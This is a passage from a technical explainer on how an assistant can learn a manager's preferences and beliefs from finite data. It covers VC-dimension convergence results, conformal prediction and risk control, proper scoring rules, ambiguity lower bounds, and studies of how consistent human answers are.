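Learning in the long run can still be possible when the VC dimension is infinite. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) studies people who make mistakes. Given a random pair of options, a person picks the one they prefer with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount. The analyst chooses the utility function that agrees with the most answers. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), an earlier paper by the same authors, shows that a similar estimator for preferences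 converges to the truth whatever the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is finite, there is also a rate of convergence that holds for everyone in the class at once.

These results are compatible with the negative one because they describe what happens for one fixed person as the sample grows. The assistant eventually learns each person's beliefs, but whatever limit the analyst sets beforehand, some people will require more questions. The results therefore offer little assurance when the assistant has to stop after 600 questions.

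Even where the rate exists, convergence can be slow. For smooth utility functions over d goods, Chambers and colleagues' bound on the distance between the estimated and true utility shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of questions. With three goods, halving the bound takes 64 times as many questions. The theorem also requires the person's true preference to belong to the assumed class, so it gives no guarantee when the model is wrong.

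### Assuming smoothness in place of a theory

One way to avoid choosing a theory is to assume only that similar situations lead to similar choices. Gauthier and colleagues use this assumption to fix a weakness in economists' tests of rationality. A *revealed-preference test* checks whether some utility function could explain all of a consumer's observed purchases. For example, a shopper fails if they buy basket A on a day when B is cheaper, and B on a day when A is cheaper. A rational consumer always passes, but an irrational one may also pass because the observed purchases gave them no chance to contradict themselves.

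The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects someone who violates the theory. To calculate it, an analyst has to specify how irrational consumers behave, and there is no obvious choice. Earlier work often assumed that they choose at random from what they can afford. Gauthier and colleagues allow any behaviour that meets a smoothness assumption called a *Lipschitz condition*, under which purchases change by at most a known number L times any change in prices and income.

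Given enough randomly drawn budgets, with probability at least 1 − δ, every smooth choice function that matches the purchases is within ε of the true one on average. When this holds and the true function is more than ε away from every rational one, no rational function in the smooth class can match the data, so the consumer fails the test. The test therefore has power of at least 1 − δ against every departure from rationality larger than ε. For a given sample, the analyst can also calculate the smallest departure the test could reliably detect.

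The required sample is large. For ℓ goods, the upper bound on the number of purchases grows roughly as L^(ℓ+1) / ε^(ℓ+3), ignoring logarithms. Detecting departures half as big multiplies this bound by about 128 with four goods and about 8,000 with ten.

Simulations suggest that the theory being tested matters as well. Gauthier and colleagues generated 500 consumers with standard preferences over four goods, distorted their behaviour by varying amounts, and measured how many purchases each test needed to detect 90% of them. For small distortions, the test of general utility maximisation needed large samples, while the test of expected utility needed only modest ones. Consumers may therefore pass the general test so often partly because it misses small violations, and expected utility may fail so often in experiments partly because its test detects negligible ones.

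The smoothness condition replaces the theory of choice used in the earlier results. Without it, a consumer could behave rationally at every sampled budget and erratically everywhere else, and no finite sample would reveal this. The condition is much weaker than utility maximisation, but it is still an assumption about the person. Suppose the manager orders 40 chairs whenever the price is $500 or less and none when it is higher. Her orders drop from 40 to 0 over a one-cent change in price, so no value of L describes her. We can reject a value of L as too small if two observed purchases differ by more than it allows, but we can't confirm that a value is large enough, since the sharpest jump may lie between two sampled prices.

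This is one reason why Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, which establish what an analyst could learn from finite data rather than supply a ready-made procedure. Applying the theorems also requires knowing the distribution from which the prices were drawn. An assistant that draws its own queries knows that distribution but would still have to guess L.

### When the cost of a mistake is also unknown

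Agnostic learning as described so far counts mistakes without weighing how serious they are. This is a problem when, unlike in the realizable case, every rule in the class makes some mistakes. Suppose one rule wrongly refuses printer paper, another wrongly refuses spare parts for the fire alarms, and each is wrong on 5% of requests. The manager would approve both kinds of purchase, so her answers give the assistant no reason to prefer either rule.

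*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that all mistakes are equally bad. Every decision on every request has some value to the person between 0 and 1, and these values may follow any pattern. The learner must find a rule whose average value is close to that of the best rule in its class.

No finite sample can reveal an arbitrary function, but the learner needs the values only for the requests it has sampled. With those values, it can pick the rule with the highest total value on the sample. If the class of rules is simple enough, a rule that does well on the sample will also do well on new requests.

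The values are hard to elicit. People are bad at putting numbers on them and better at comparing them, but asking the manager whether she would approve or refuse a single request doesn't show how much it matters relative to another. If the learner asks only single-request questions, its loss compared with the best rule can stay large however many she answers. Bhatia and colleagues therefore let the learner ask about several requests together, for example whether she would rather it got the printer paper right and the alarm parts wrong, or the other way round. A *k-comparison* is a question of this kind about k requests.

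The algorithm first finds the request with the most at stake and then measures every other request against it. With k = 16, the assistant might begin by asking whether getting eight orders of printer paper right would matter more than getting four orders of alarm parts right. If so, an order of paper has more than half as much at stake as an order of parts. Each further question halves the remaining range, so three questions per request determine its stake to within an eighth of the largest stake. For 400 sampled requests, the procedure takes about 2,000 questions, including the simple ones.

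The resulting rule falls short of the best in the class by at most the usual sampling error plus a term proportional to

(1/k) × (the share of sampled requests on which the best rule is wrong).

Bhatia and colleagues also prove that the 1/k cannot be improved in general. For every k of at least 2, there are problems in which any method loses an amount proportional to 1/k, even with unlimited data. The second factor shows the effect of a wrong model. If some rule in the class gets every sampled request right, the whole term is zero, because a rule that makes no mistakes is best however bad each mistake would have been. So not knowing the person's values does harm only when no rule in the class describes their decisions correctly.

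The method assumes nothing about what the manager values, but it does assume she can answer the questions. She has to add up the stakes in 16 purchases in her head, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that larger comparisons could bring more noise and bias. They allow for noise by repeating each question and taking the average answer. If she answers wrongly 30% of the time, this multiplies the number of questions by at least six. It also requires her errors to be independent across repetitions, which is doubtful if she remembers her earlier answers.

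## What does conformal prediction promise about the next answer?

The bounds so far limit how often a predictor is wrong when it makes one guess per query. With conformal prediction, the assistant instead chooses an acceptable rate of misses, say 10%, and the method gives as many possible answers to each query as it needs to stay within that rate.

Suppose the manager now rates each request from 1 ("refuse outright") to 5 ("approve at once"). The assistant has her ratings of 600 randomly drawn requests. For the next request, the goal is a set of ratings that contains hers with probability at least 90%.

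### From scores to a set of ratings

The simplest version of the method is *split conformal prediction*, which has four steps.

1. The assistant fits any predictor to 501 of the ratings. For a given request, the predictor might output 3.8.
2. It uses the other 99 requests as *calibration queries*. Each gets a score for how badly the manager's actual rating fits the prediction. Here the score is the distance between the two, so a prediction of 3.8 and a rating of 5 give a score of 1.2.
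3. It sorts the n calibration scores and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as its threshold, where α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.1.
4. For a new request, it outputs every rating that would score no more than the threshold. If the prediction is 3.8, the ratings within 1.1 of it are 3 and 4.

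Other scores work, as long as the assistant chooses one before it looks at the calibration answers. When the answers are "approve" and "refuse", a common score is the negative of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. If the threshold is −0.3, the set contains every answer with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A request with a predicted 80% chance of approval gets "approve" alone, while one with a 60% chance gets both answers. For numerical ratings, the assistant can divide each distance by an estimate of how unpredictable the request is, which gives wider sets to less predictable requests.

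### Why the set contains her rating

The proof needs only exchangeability, which holds here because the 99 calibration requests and the next request are all picked at random from the same file. If the assistant could also see the manager's rating of the next request, it could calculate that request's score and would have 100 scores in total. If there are no ties, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

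The set contains her rating exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has probability 90/100. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general version of this argument:

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new query also takes a place in the ranking. With 100 calibration queries, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st. With eight queries, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every rating. A useful set therefore requires at least nine calibration queries for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

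Ties can only raise the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The guarantee no longer holds if the assistant uses the calibration queries to pick the better of two predictors, as with a held-out test.

### What a poor predictor costs

The proof doesn't require the predictor to be accurate. Suppose it guesses 3 for every request, so that every score is 0, 1 or 2. If the manager gave a 1 or a 5 to at least ten of the 99 calibration requests, the 90th smallest score is 2. Every set then contains all five ratings, so it is certain to include the manager's next rating but doesn't help predict it.

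This is still a better way to fail than a Bayesian model's. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) note in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* that a Bayesian 90% prediction set can miss far more than 10% of the time if the model's assumptions are wrong. They would rather have wrong assumptions widen the sets than reduce coverage. The assistant can get some of the benefits of both methods by using a Bayesian model's predicted probabilities as its conformal score. This choice gives the smallest valid sets on average if the model is correct, and the sets keep their coverage even if it is wrong.

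Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the widths of conformal intervals for real human ratings. A language model scored texts from 1 to 5, and nine conformal methods used the weight it gave each score to produce an interval for the human rating, aiming for 90% coverage. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method's intervals for the consistency of summaries averaged 0.69 points wide and covered 90.9% of the ratings. For about 200 pieces of reasoning on reading-comprehension questions, a different method covered 96.7% of the ratings, but its intervals averaged 3.82 points wide, nearly the full 4-point range from 1 to 5.

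Some results fell well short of the target. On the reading-comprehension data, one method covered only 68.9% of the ratings, averaged over 30 random splits into calibration and test halves. Random halves of a fixed dataset are exchangeable whatever the raters think, and chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap over 30 splits. The gap more likely comes from how the method was fitted or calibrated, for instance from using the same ratings for both.

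### How good is this particular calibration?

The 90% in the theorem is *marginal coverage*, an average over both calibration samples and new queries. But an assistant will typically calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of requests. The manager therefore cares about *calibration-conditional coverage*, the share of new ratings that sets built with this threshold will contain. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that this share is fixed after calibration but varies between calibration samples.

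For continuous scores and independent draws, the distribution of the coverage is known exactly. If each score is replaced by its percentile among all possible scores, the calibration scores become 99 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of them. The coverage therefore follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. There is a 46% chance that the coverage is below 90%, and a 6% chance that it is below 85%. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail to measure how often calibration produces low coverage.

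A larger calibration sample narrows the spread, to about one percentage point with 999 queries. The assistant can also use a more conservative threshold. If it takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, coverage is at least 90% with probability about 97%, which is a PAC guarantee. The exact binomial bound leads to the same choice, because four misses in 99 queries give a 95% upper bound of 9.0% on the miss rate, while five would give a bound above 10%.

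The manager will see more variation than this because she will judge the assistant on a limited number of requests. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of the observed coverage over a batch of future queries. With 99 calibration queries, the observed coverage over the next 100 requests has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so 85 hits in 100 is no sign of a problem.

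### Coverage for a particular request

Even with an excellent calibration sample, the misses can be concentrated in one kind of request. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests in the file are for safety equipment, and the sets contain the manager's rating for 500 of those and 8,500 of the other 9,000. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but it is 94% on ordinary requests and 50% on safety equipment, where a mistake could hurt somebody. This can easily happen with a single threshold, because a distance of 1.1 may be more than enough for stationery and much too small for fire doors.

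*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect from a drug. The doctor's statements could be right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. A patient would presumably want *query-conditional coverage*, which holds for that patient's own age, history and symptoms.

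A set with only one answer can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose the possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", and half the sets contain both while the other half contain only one. The sets with both answers always include the right one, so if overall coverage is 90%, all the misses are among the single-answer sets. The assistant is then wrong on 20% of the requests where it looks sure.

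No prior-free method can fix this for every query at once and still be informative. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, when answers are numerical and queries never repeat exactly, a method with query-conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that also applies when there are only a few possible answers.

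The same reasoning applies to the manager's file with a small adjustment. For any request and any rating, say 2, we can imagine a colleague who gives that request a 2 and agrees with the manager about all the others. There is a 94% chance that the assistant's 600 sampled requests leave this one out, in which case the two people give identical answers and the assistant outputs the same set for both. The colleague's set must contain 2 at least 90% of the time, so the manager's must contain 2 at least 84% of the time, whatever her real rating is. The same goes for the other four ratings, so her set must contain at least 4.2 of the five ratings on average. The assistant could do about as well without asking her anything, by listing all five ratings 90% of the time and none of them otherwise.

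Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold within every subgroup above a certain size. Suppose the assistant wants 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the requests. A crude solution is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses would then be at most 1% of all requests, so even if they all fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most a tenth of it. Their main theorem, again for numerical answers and queries that never repeat, shows that no method can give essentially narrower intervals on average than this kind of crude solution. With 99 calibration queries, 99% coverage requires using the largest calibration score as the threshold.

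### Groups chosen in advance

The assistant can't guarantee coverage for every subgroup that anyone might think of later. But if it names a few groups before it sees the calibration answers, it can calculate a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% both for safety equipment and for everything else.

Each group needs its own calibration queries. A random sample of 99 requests would include about ten for safety equipment. With exactly ten, the rule takes the largest score, and the calibration-conditional coverage has a standard deviation of about 8 points. The assistant would do better to draw 99 requests at random from each group.

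When groups overlap, as "safety equipment" and "over $5,000" do, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for every group that contains the request and use the largest. They show that the resulting intervals can be close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of calibration queries in the smallest group. If the collection is flexible enough, the guarantee again requires intervals as wide as those of the crude solution.

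The assistant can also group requests by the manager's answer. This matters when one answer is rare. For example, Anthropic's users rarely reject permission prompts, so sets that contain only "approve" would miss every rejection and still have high overall coverage. To prevent this, the assistant tests each candidate answer only against calibration queries that received that answer. For 90% coverage, it needs at least nine rejections before it can leave "reject" out of any set. A sample of 99 prompts would contain only about three, so every set would have to include "reject". Collecting nine would take about 300 prompts on average.

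Repeated answers to the same query also help. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses them to prove a "second-moment" guarantee, which limits the average squared miss rate across queries. Squaring gives extra weight to queries with high miss rates, so the limit is harder to meet when misses are concentrated on a few queries. The guarantee still doesn't ensure coverage for each query.

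### Limiting a loss instead of a miss

A count of misses treats them all as equally bad. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to limit an expected loss. Suppose each request is now a list of items, and the manager strikes out the ones she won't pay for. The assistant flags every item whose predicted chance of refusal is above a cutoff. The loss on a list is the share of refused items that the assistant failed to flag, and the aim is to keep the expected loss at or below 10%.

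Let λ measure how cautious the assistant is, so that a larger λ means a lower cutoff and more flags. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration list i, and let B be the largest possible loss, here 1. The assistant picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 lists and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, this allows nine misses in 99, and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

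The proof resembles the rank argument. If the next list's losses were also available, the assistant could pick the smallest λ at which the average loss over all 100 lists was at most 10%. By exchangeability, the next list's expected loss at that λ would be at most 10%. The actual rule can't use that list's loss, so it substitutes the worst case, B. The λ it picks is therefore at least as large, and since a larger λ never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most 10%.

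In one test, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so individual splits could exceed the limit.

Losses can also be measured in dollars, but the largest possible loss then limits how low the guaranteed expected loss can be. If a mistake can cost up to $10,000 and the assistant has 99 calibration queries, the term B/(n + 1) alone is $100. The assistant therefore can't certify an expected loss below $100 per request unless it always uses its most cautious setting.

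The last step of the proof requires the loss to be *monotone*, meaning that it never rises as λ rises. The share of refused items left unflagged is monotone, but the share of flags that are false alarms can rise or fall with an added flag, depending on whether that flag is right. Without monotonicity, the rule can pick a λ that looks good only by luck, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues construct a case where the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B.

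Their repair replaces the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any higher one. This restores the guarantee, but it makes the assistant very cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with a gentler repair that adjusts only the average loss, but the gentler repair's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds how far the chosen setting moves when one data point is left out. Another option is to test the settings in a fixed order, as Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues do for recommendation lists in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022).

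### One person's answers or many people's

All these guarantees concern the next member of an exchangeable sequence, so their meaning depends on what is in the sequence. If the 99 calibration answers all come from one manager, the guarantee is about her next answer. If they instead come from 99 randomly chosen managers, one answer each, the guarantee is about one answer from a 100th manager drawn from the same population.

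In the second case, the 90% is an average over people. The sets could contain 98% of the ratings for nine managers in ten and only 18% for the tenth, whose views are unusual. The average therefore doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for a manager with unusual views, and she may not know that her views are unusual.

Mixing the two kinds of data can break the guarantee. Suppose the company collects 33 answers from each of three managers and treats them as 99 exchangeable answers. In the extreme case, the predictor's error is about the same on every answer from one manager but differs greatly between managers, so the 99 answers contain little more information than three. The 90th smallest score then belongs to the least predictable of the three managers. A fourth manager has a one-in-four chance of being less predictable than all three, in which case her ratings would nearly always fall outside the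 sets. Coverage is therefore about 75%.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, give several methods for predicting a new person's answer. The simplest is to draw one answer at random from each person and discard the rest. This restores exchangeability but reduces 600 answers from 30 managers to 30. When a guarantee is essential, they prefer to repeat the draw many times and combine the results. At a nominal coverage of 90%, this method guarantees only 80%, though its coverage in practice is close to 90%.

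If a manager has already answered some queries, the company can calibrate on her answers alone. It can still use other managers' answers to build the predictor, because the rank argument holds for any predictor fixed before calibration. Nine answers from her are enough for prediction sets with 90% marginal coverage, but with so few, the coverage conditional on those nine answers has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

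Her own answers stop being exchangeable if the assistant uses each one to decide what to ask next. Stanton and colleagues face this problem because their algorithm, which searches for the best option, picks each query based on earlier results. They weight the earlier queries to account for the change in how the algorithm chooses the next one, but concede that the coverage theorem doesn't apply to data collected this way.

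## Do correctly predicted answers show what a person believes?

The guarantees so far cover the manager's answers but not her beliefs. Even if an assistant correctly predicted her answer to every request in the file, its predictions might not show what she thinks is true.

### Same choices, different beliefs

Suppose a vendor wants payment in advance for a machine and may never deliver it. An optimistic manager thinks delivery is 60% likely and values the machine at $10,000. A pessimistic manager thinks delivery is 30% likely and values the machine at $20,000. The order's expected value is $6,000 for both managers (0.6 × $10,000 and 0.3 × $20,000), so both approve any price below $6,000 and refuse any price above it. A single predictor is right about both managers at every price, although the optimist thinks delivery is twice as likely as the pessimist does.

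Asking about a price due only on delivery could tell the managers apart. Each would approve any price below the machine's value to them, so at $15,000 the optimist would refuse and the pessimist would approve. But this works only if a dollar is worth the same to the manager whether or not the machine arrives. Suppose the pessimist would need cash to install the machine, so that a dollar is worth 2 to her if it arrives and 4/7 if it doesn't. If she pays c thousand dollars on delivery, she expects a gain of 0.3 × (20 − 2c), so her limit is $10,000, the same as the optimist's. If she pays in advance, she expects a gain of 0.3 × (20 − 2c) − 0.7 × (4/7)c = 6 − c, so her limit is still $6,000.

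Decision theorists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs. Let μ be the manager's probability of delivery, and let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities an option gives her with and without delivery. She ranks options by

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₀.

Replacing μ with any other probability m between 0 and 1 leaves the sum unchanged if we also multiply u₁ by μ/m and u₀ by (1 − μ)/(1 − m), so the new belief and utilities lead to the same choices. For μ = 0.6 and m = 0.3, the multipliers are 2 and 4/7, which are the pessimist's numbers. Tsakas (2021) explains in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that even a complete record of someone's preferences between bets would therefore not identify their beliefs.

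*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) discusses a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. He may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks it unlikely, because the winnings would mean little to him without her. To address this, Tsakas proposes adding a *proxy*, a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the original event is settled.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether courier A or courier B carries the machine, and the manager doesn't care which one did once she knows whether it arrived. The assistant offers her bets on the courier that pay only if the machine arrives. A dollar is then worth the same to her whichever courier she bets on, so her choices reveal her odds. Suppose they show that she gives courier A a 60% chance if the machine arrives, and similar bets show 35% if it doesn't. Courier A's overall chance is 50%, so her probability μ that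 the machine arrives satisfies 0.6μ + 0.35(1 − μ) = 0.5, which gives μ = 0.6.

Baccelli (2017) argues in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices. The courier example is consistent with this. The same rescaling works on the larger set of events, so bets alone can't confirm that the manager has no stake in the courier.

### Paying for an honest probability

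The assistant could instead ask the manager for a probability and pay her according to its accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment scheme under which an honest report gives the highest expected payment. For a reported probability r, one such rule pays

- $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the machine arrives
- $100 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't.

If a manager's belief is p, reporting r instead of p lowers her expected payment by $100 × (r − p)². The optimist expects $76 from reporting 60% and $67 from reporting 30%, while the pessimist expects $79 from reporting 30% and $70 from reporting 60%. How much each manager values the machine doesn't matter, because the report doesn't affect whether the machine arrives. If both managers care only about expected dollars, the rule distinguishes them even though they make identical purchasing decisions.

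A risk-averse manager will move her report towards 50% to make the two payments more equal. For example, if her utility is the square root of the payment and she believes the probability is 30%, her best report is about 35%. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The person wins the prize if her prediction error is smaller than a random number, and gets a smaller prize otherwise. Her report then affects only her chance of winning, so her attitude to risk doesn't change what she should report.

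State-dependent utility remains a problem even with this rule. If a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to the pessimist when there is a delivery and 4/7 when there isn't, she gives the two outcomes weights of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4, so her best report is 60%, the same as the optimist's.

Tsakas's 2021 paper gives a way to detect this with one more question. In the manager's case, the question could involve a cash prize and a free upgrade to express shipping, which makes delivery more likely. She chooses between a coin toss that gives her both on heads and nothing on tails, and one that gives her only the prize on heads and only the upgrade on tails. If money is worth more to her when the machine arrives, she will want the prize and the upgrade together, so choosing the first toss shows that her reported probability was too high. Choosing the second shows that it was too low, and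 indifference shows that it was honest. Her choice shows the direction of the error but not its size.

The manager also has to make an honest effort. Reporting 55% when she believes 60% costs her an expected 25 cents, so she has little reason to think harder. Explaining the incentives can also make reports less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that when participants had clear information about the binarized rule's payments, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports tended towards the centre, and participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the payment figures. In the published version, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) add that most people who chose directly among the incentives did not pick the option that was theoretically best for them.

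Scoring rules also need an outcome to score. If the manager refuses the order, nobody learns whether the vendor would have delivered.

### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

If the assistant already knows the manager's beliefs, it can infer what she values from her choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a person who sees some evidence and makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is right. An observer wants to learn how the person weighs the two possible mistakes.

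Suppose the manager must refuse vendors who will default and approve the rest. Let c be her loss from wrongly refusing a vendor and 1 − c her loss from wrongly approving one. (Only the ratio matters, so the two losses can be scaled to add up to 1.) If the probability of default is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from refusing and q(1 − c) from approving, so she should refuse whenever q is at least c. If she starts refusing at a 20% risk, then c = 0.2, and she treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

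To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near her threshold are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions give a five-point margin with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

If every vendor is obviously sound or obviously about to default, p_c is zero. The manager approves the sound vendors and refuses the others whatever her value of c. A predictor can then be right every time, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can learn how she weighs the two mistakes, however many of her decisions it observes.

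The positive result assumes that both the person and the observer know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, the earlier problem returns, because the same refusals fit different beliefs. A manager who starts refusing at a true risk of 20% may judge that risk correctly and have c = 0.2, or she may think it is 40% and have c = 0.4.

The result can still hold for some kinds of poor decision-making. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, an emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same formula applies, with the case density measured on the risk as judged from that information. If the observer doesn't know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² and with the VC dimension of all the rules the doctor might be using. This case also requires a smoothness condition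 on how the possible ways of deciding relate to one another, and Laidlaw and Russell construct an example where c cannot be identified without it.

Knowing only that a person's decisions are close to optimal is not enough to determine c, even with unlimited data. Suppose risks are spread evenly and the manager's costs make 30% the optimal threshold, but she uses 20%. Her expected loss rises from 0.105 to 0.110, an increase of less than 5%. An observer who allows for mistakes of this size can't tell whether her true c is 0.2 or 0.3.

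### Questions with more than one reading

An answer can also mislead because the question is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is this purchase acceptable?" The manager may take this to mean "Does it follow the rules?", while the assistant's designers meant "Do you want it?", and the correct answers to these two questions might differ on 20% of requests. The manager's answers can't reveal which reading the designers intended, because they don't depend on it.

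On the disputed requests, every guess is wrong under one of the readings. A predictor's error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least 20%, so the larger is at least 10%. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) generalises this argument. The *diameter* of a class of possible answer patterns is the largest share of queries on which two of them disagree. If the observed answers have the same distribution whichever pattern is intended, every learner's worst-case expected error is at least half the diameter, however large the sample. When there are only two readings, picking one by a coin flip achieves this lower bound.

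A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because a predictor could match all the manager's actual answers and still be wrong on 20% of requests under the designers' reading.

Anahtarci's main application is to language models that label data. A label is *admissible* for an input if the model gives it at least a chosen probability, say 20%. The class contains every pattern that assigns an admissible label to each input, so its diameter is the share of inputs with more than one admissible label. An auditor can estimate this share without knowing the correct labels.

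Anahtarci audited a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on 100 inputs. With one prompt for moderating comments, both labels were admissible on 29% of inputs at the 20% threshold. Subtracting a 12.2-point margin for sampling error and halving the result gives a floor of 8.4% on the worst-case error, with 90% confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a floor of zero, as they should. But a floor of zero doesn't show that a task is unambiguous. A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label.

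The audit covers only one model, one prompt and one distribution of inputs, and it measures the model's uncertainty rather than human disagreement about what the instruction means. The class also includes patterns that switch interpretation from one comment to the next, which no sensible reader would do. Anahtarci tried to extend the result to two coherent readings written out in words, but the audit could not rule out that these readings gave inadmissible labels on up to 49% of inputs. The theorem is more general than the experiment. In practice, it means that a clearer question or a follow-up about which reading applies can lower the floor, but more answers of the same kind won't.

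### Beliefs about the assistant

The manager's answers may also depend on what she thinks of the assistant. If she refuses to let it renegotiate a contract, she may be happy with the contract, or she may want a better one but expect the assistant to negotiate badly. In the second case, her answer could change after she sees the assistant negotiate well, even though her goals haven't changed.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect the comparisons people provide for training AI. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair.

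After quality checks, the analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that beliefs about an agent can change stated preferences, but it is weak evidence about how much they do in ordinary data collection.

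Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent learned to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs. The agent usually did better when the simulated labeller had accurate beliefs about it. When it acted at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the labeller expected this and −8.5 if the labeller expected perfect play. But when it acted at random 10% of the time, it did better if the labeller expected perfect play (3.1 against 1.5).

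### How often people change their answers

People do not always repeat their answers, even when the question and the assistant stay the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants analyzed departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three uncontroversial comparisons, but 12–14% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five were perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 8–20% of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

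Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, and they were less consistent when a model of their own preferences rated the patients as nearly equal. This complicates Laidlaw and Russell's method, because decisions near the threshold are the most informative about c, but people are least likely to repeat them.

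In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answers about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. These participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, so doctors making real ones may be more consistent.

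A held-out bound remains valid when a person answers inconsistently, but the inconsistency limits how low the bound can go. Suppose 30% of the manager's requests are difficult, and she departs from her usual answer on 14% of those and 1% of the rest. Even a predictor that always guesses her usual answer has an error rate of 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 1% = 4.9%. In a test on 300 held-out queries, it would make about 15 mistakes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 7.6% on its error rate. More queries would bring the bound closer to 4.9%, but the assistant could not reliably certify anything lower. Repeating her last answer to the same request would be worse, since two independent answers to a difficult request would differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

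The assistant may care more about her usual answer than about her answer on a particular day. Let e be the predictor's error rate against her usual answers, and suppose she departs from them with probability η on every request. Its observed error rate is then

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

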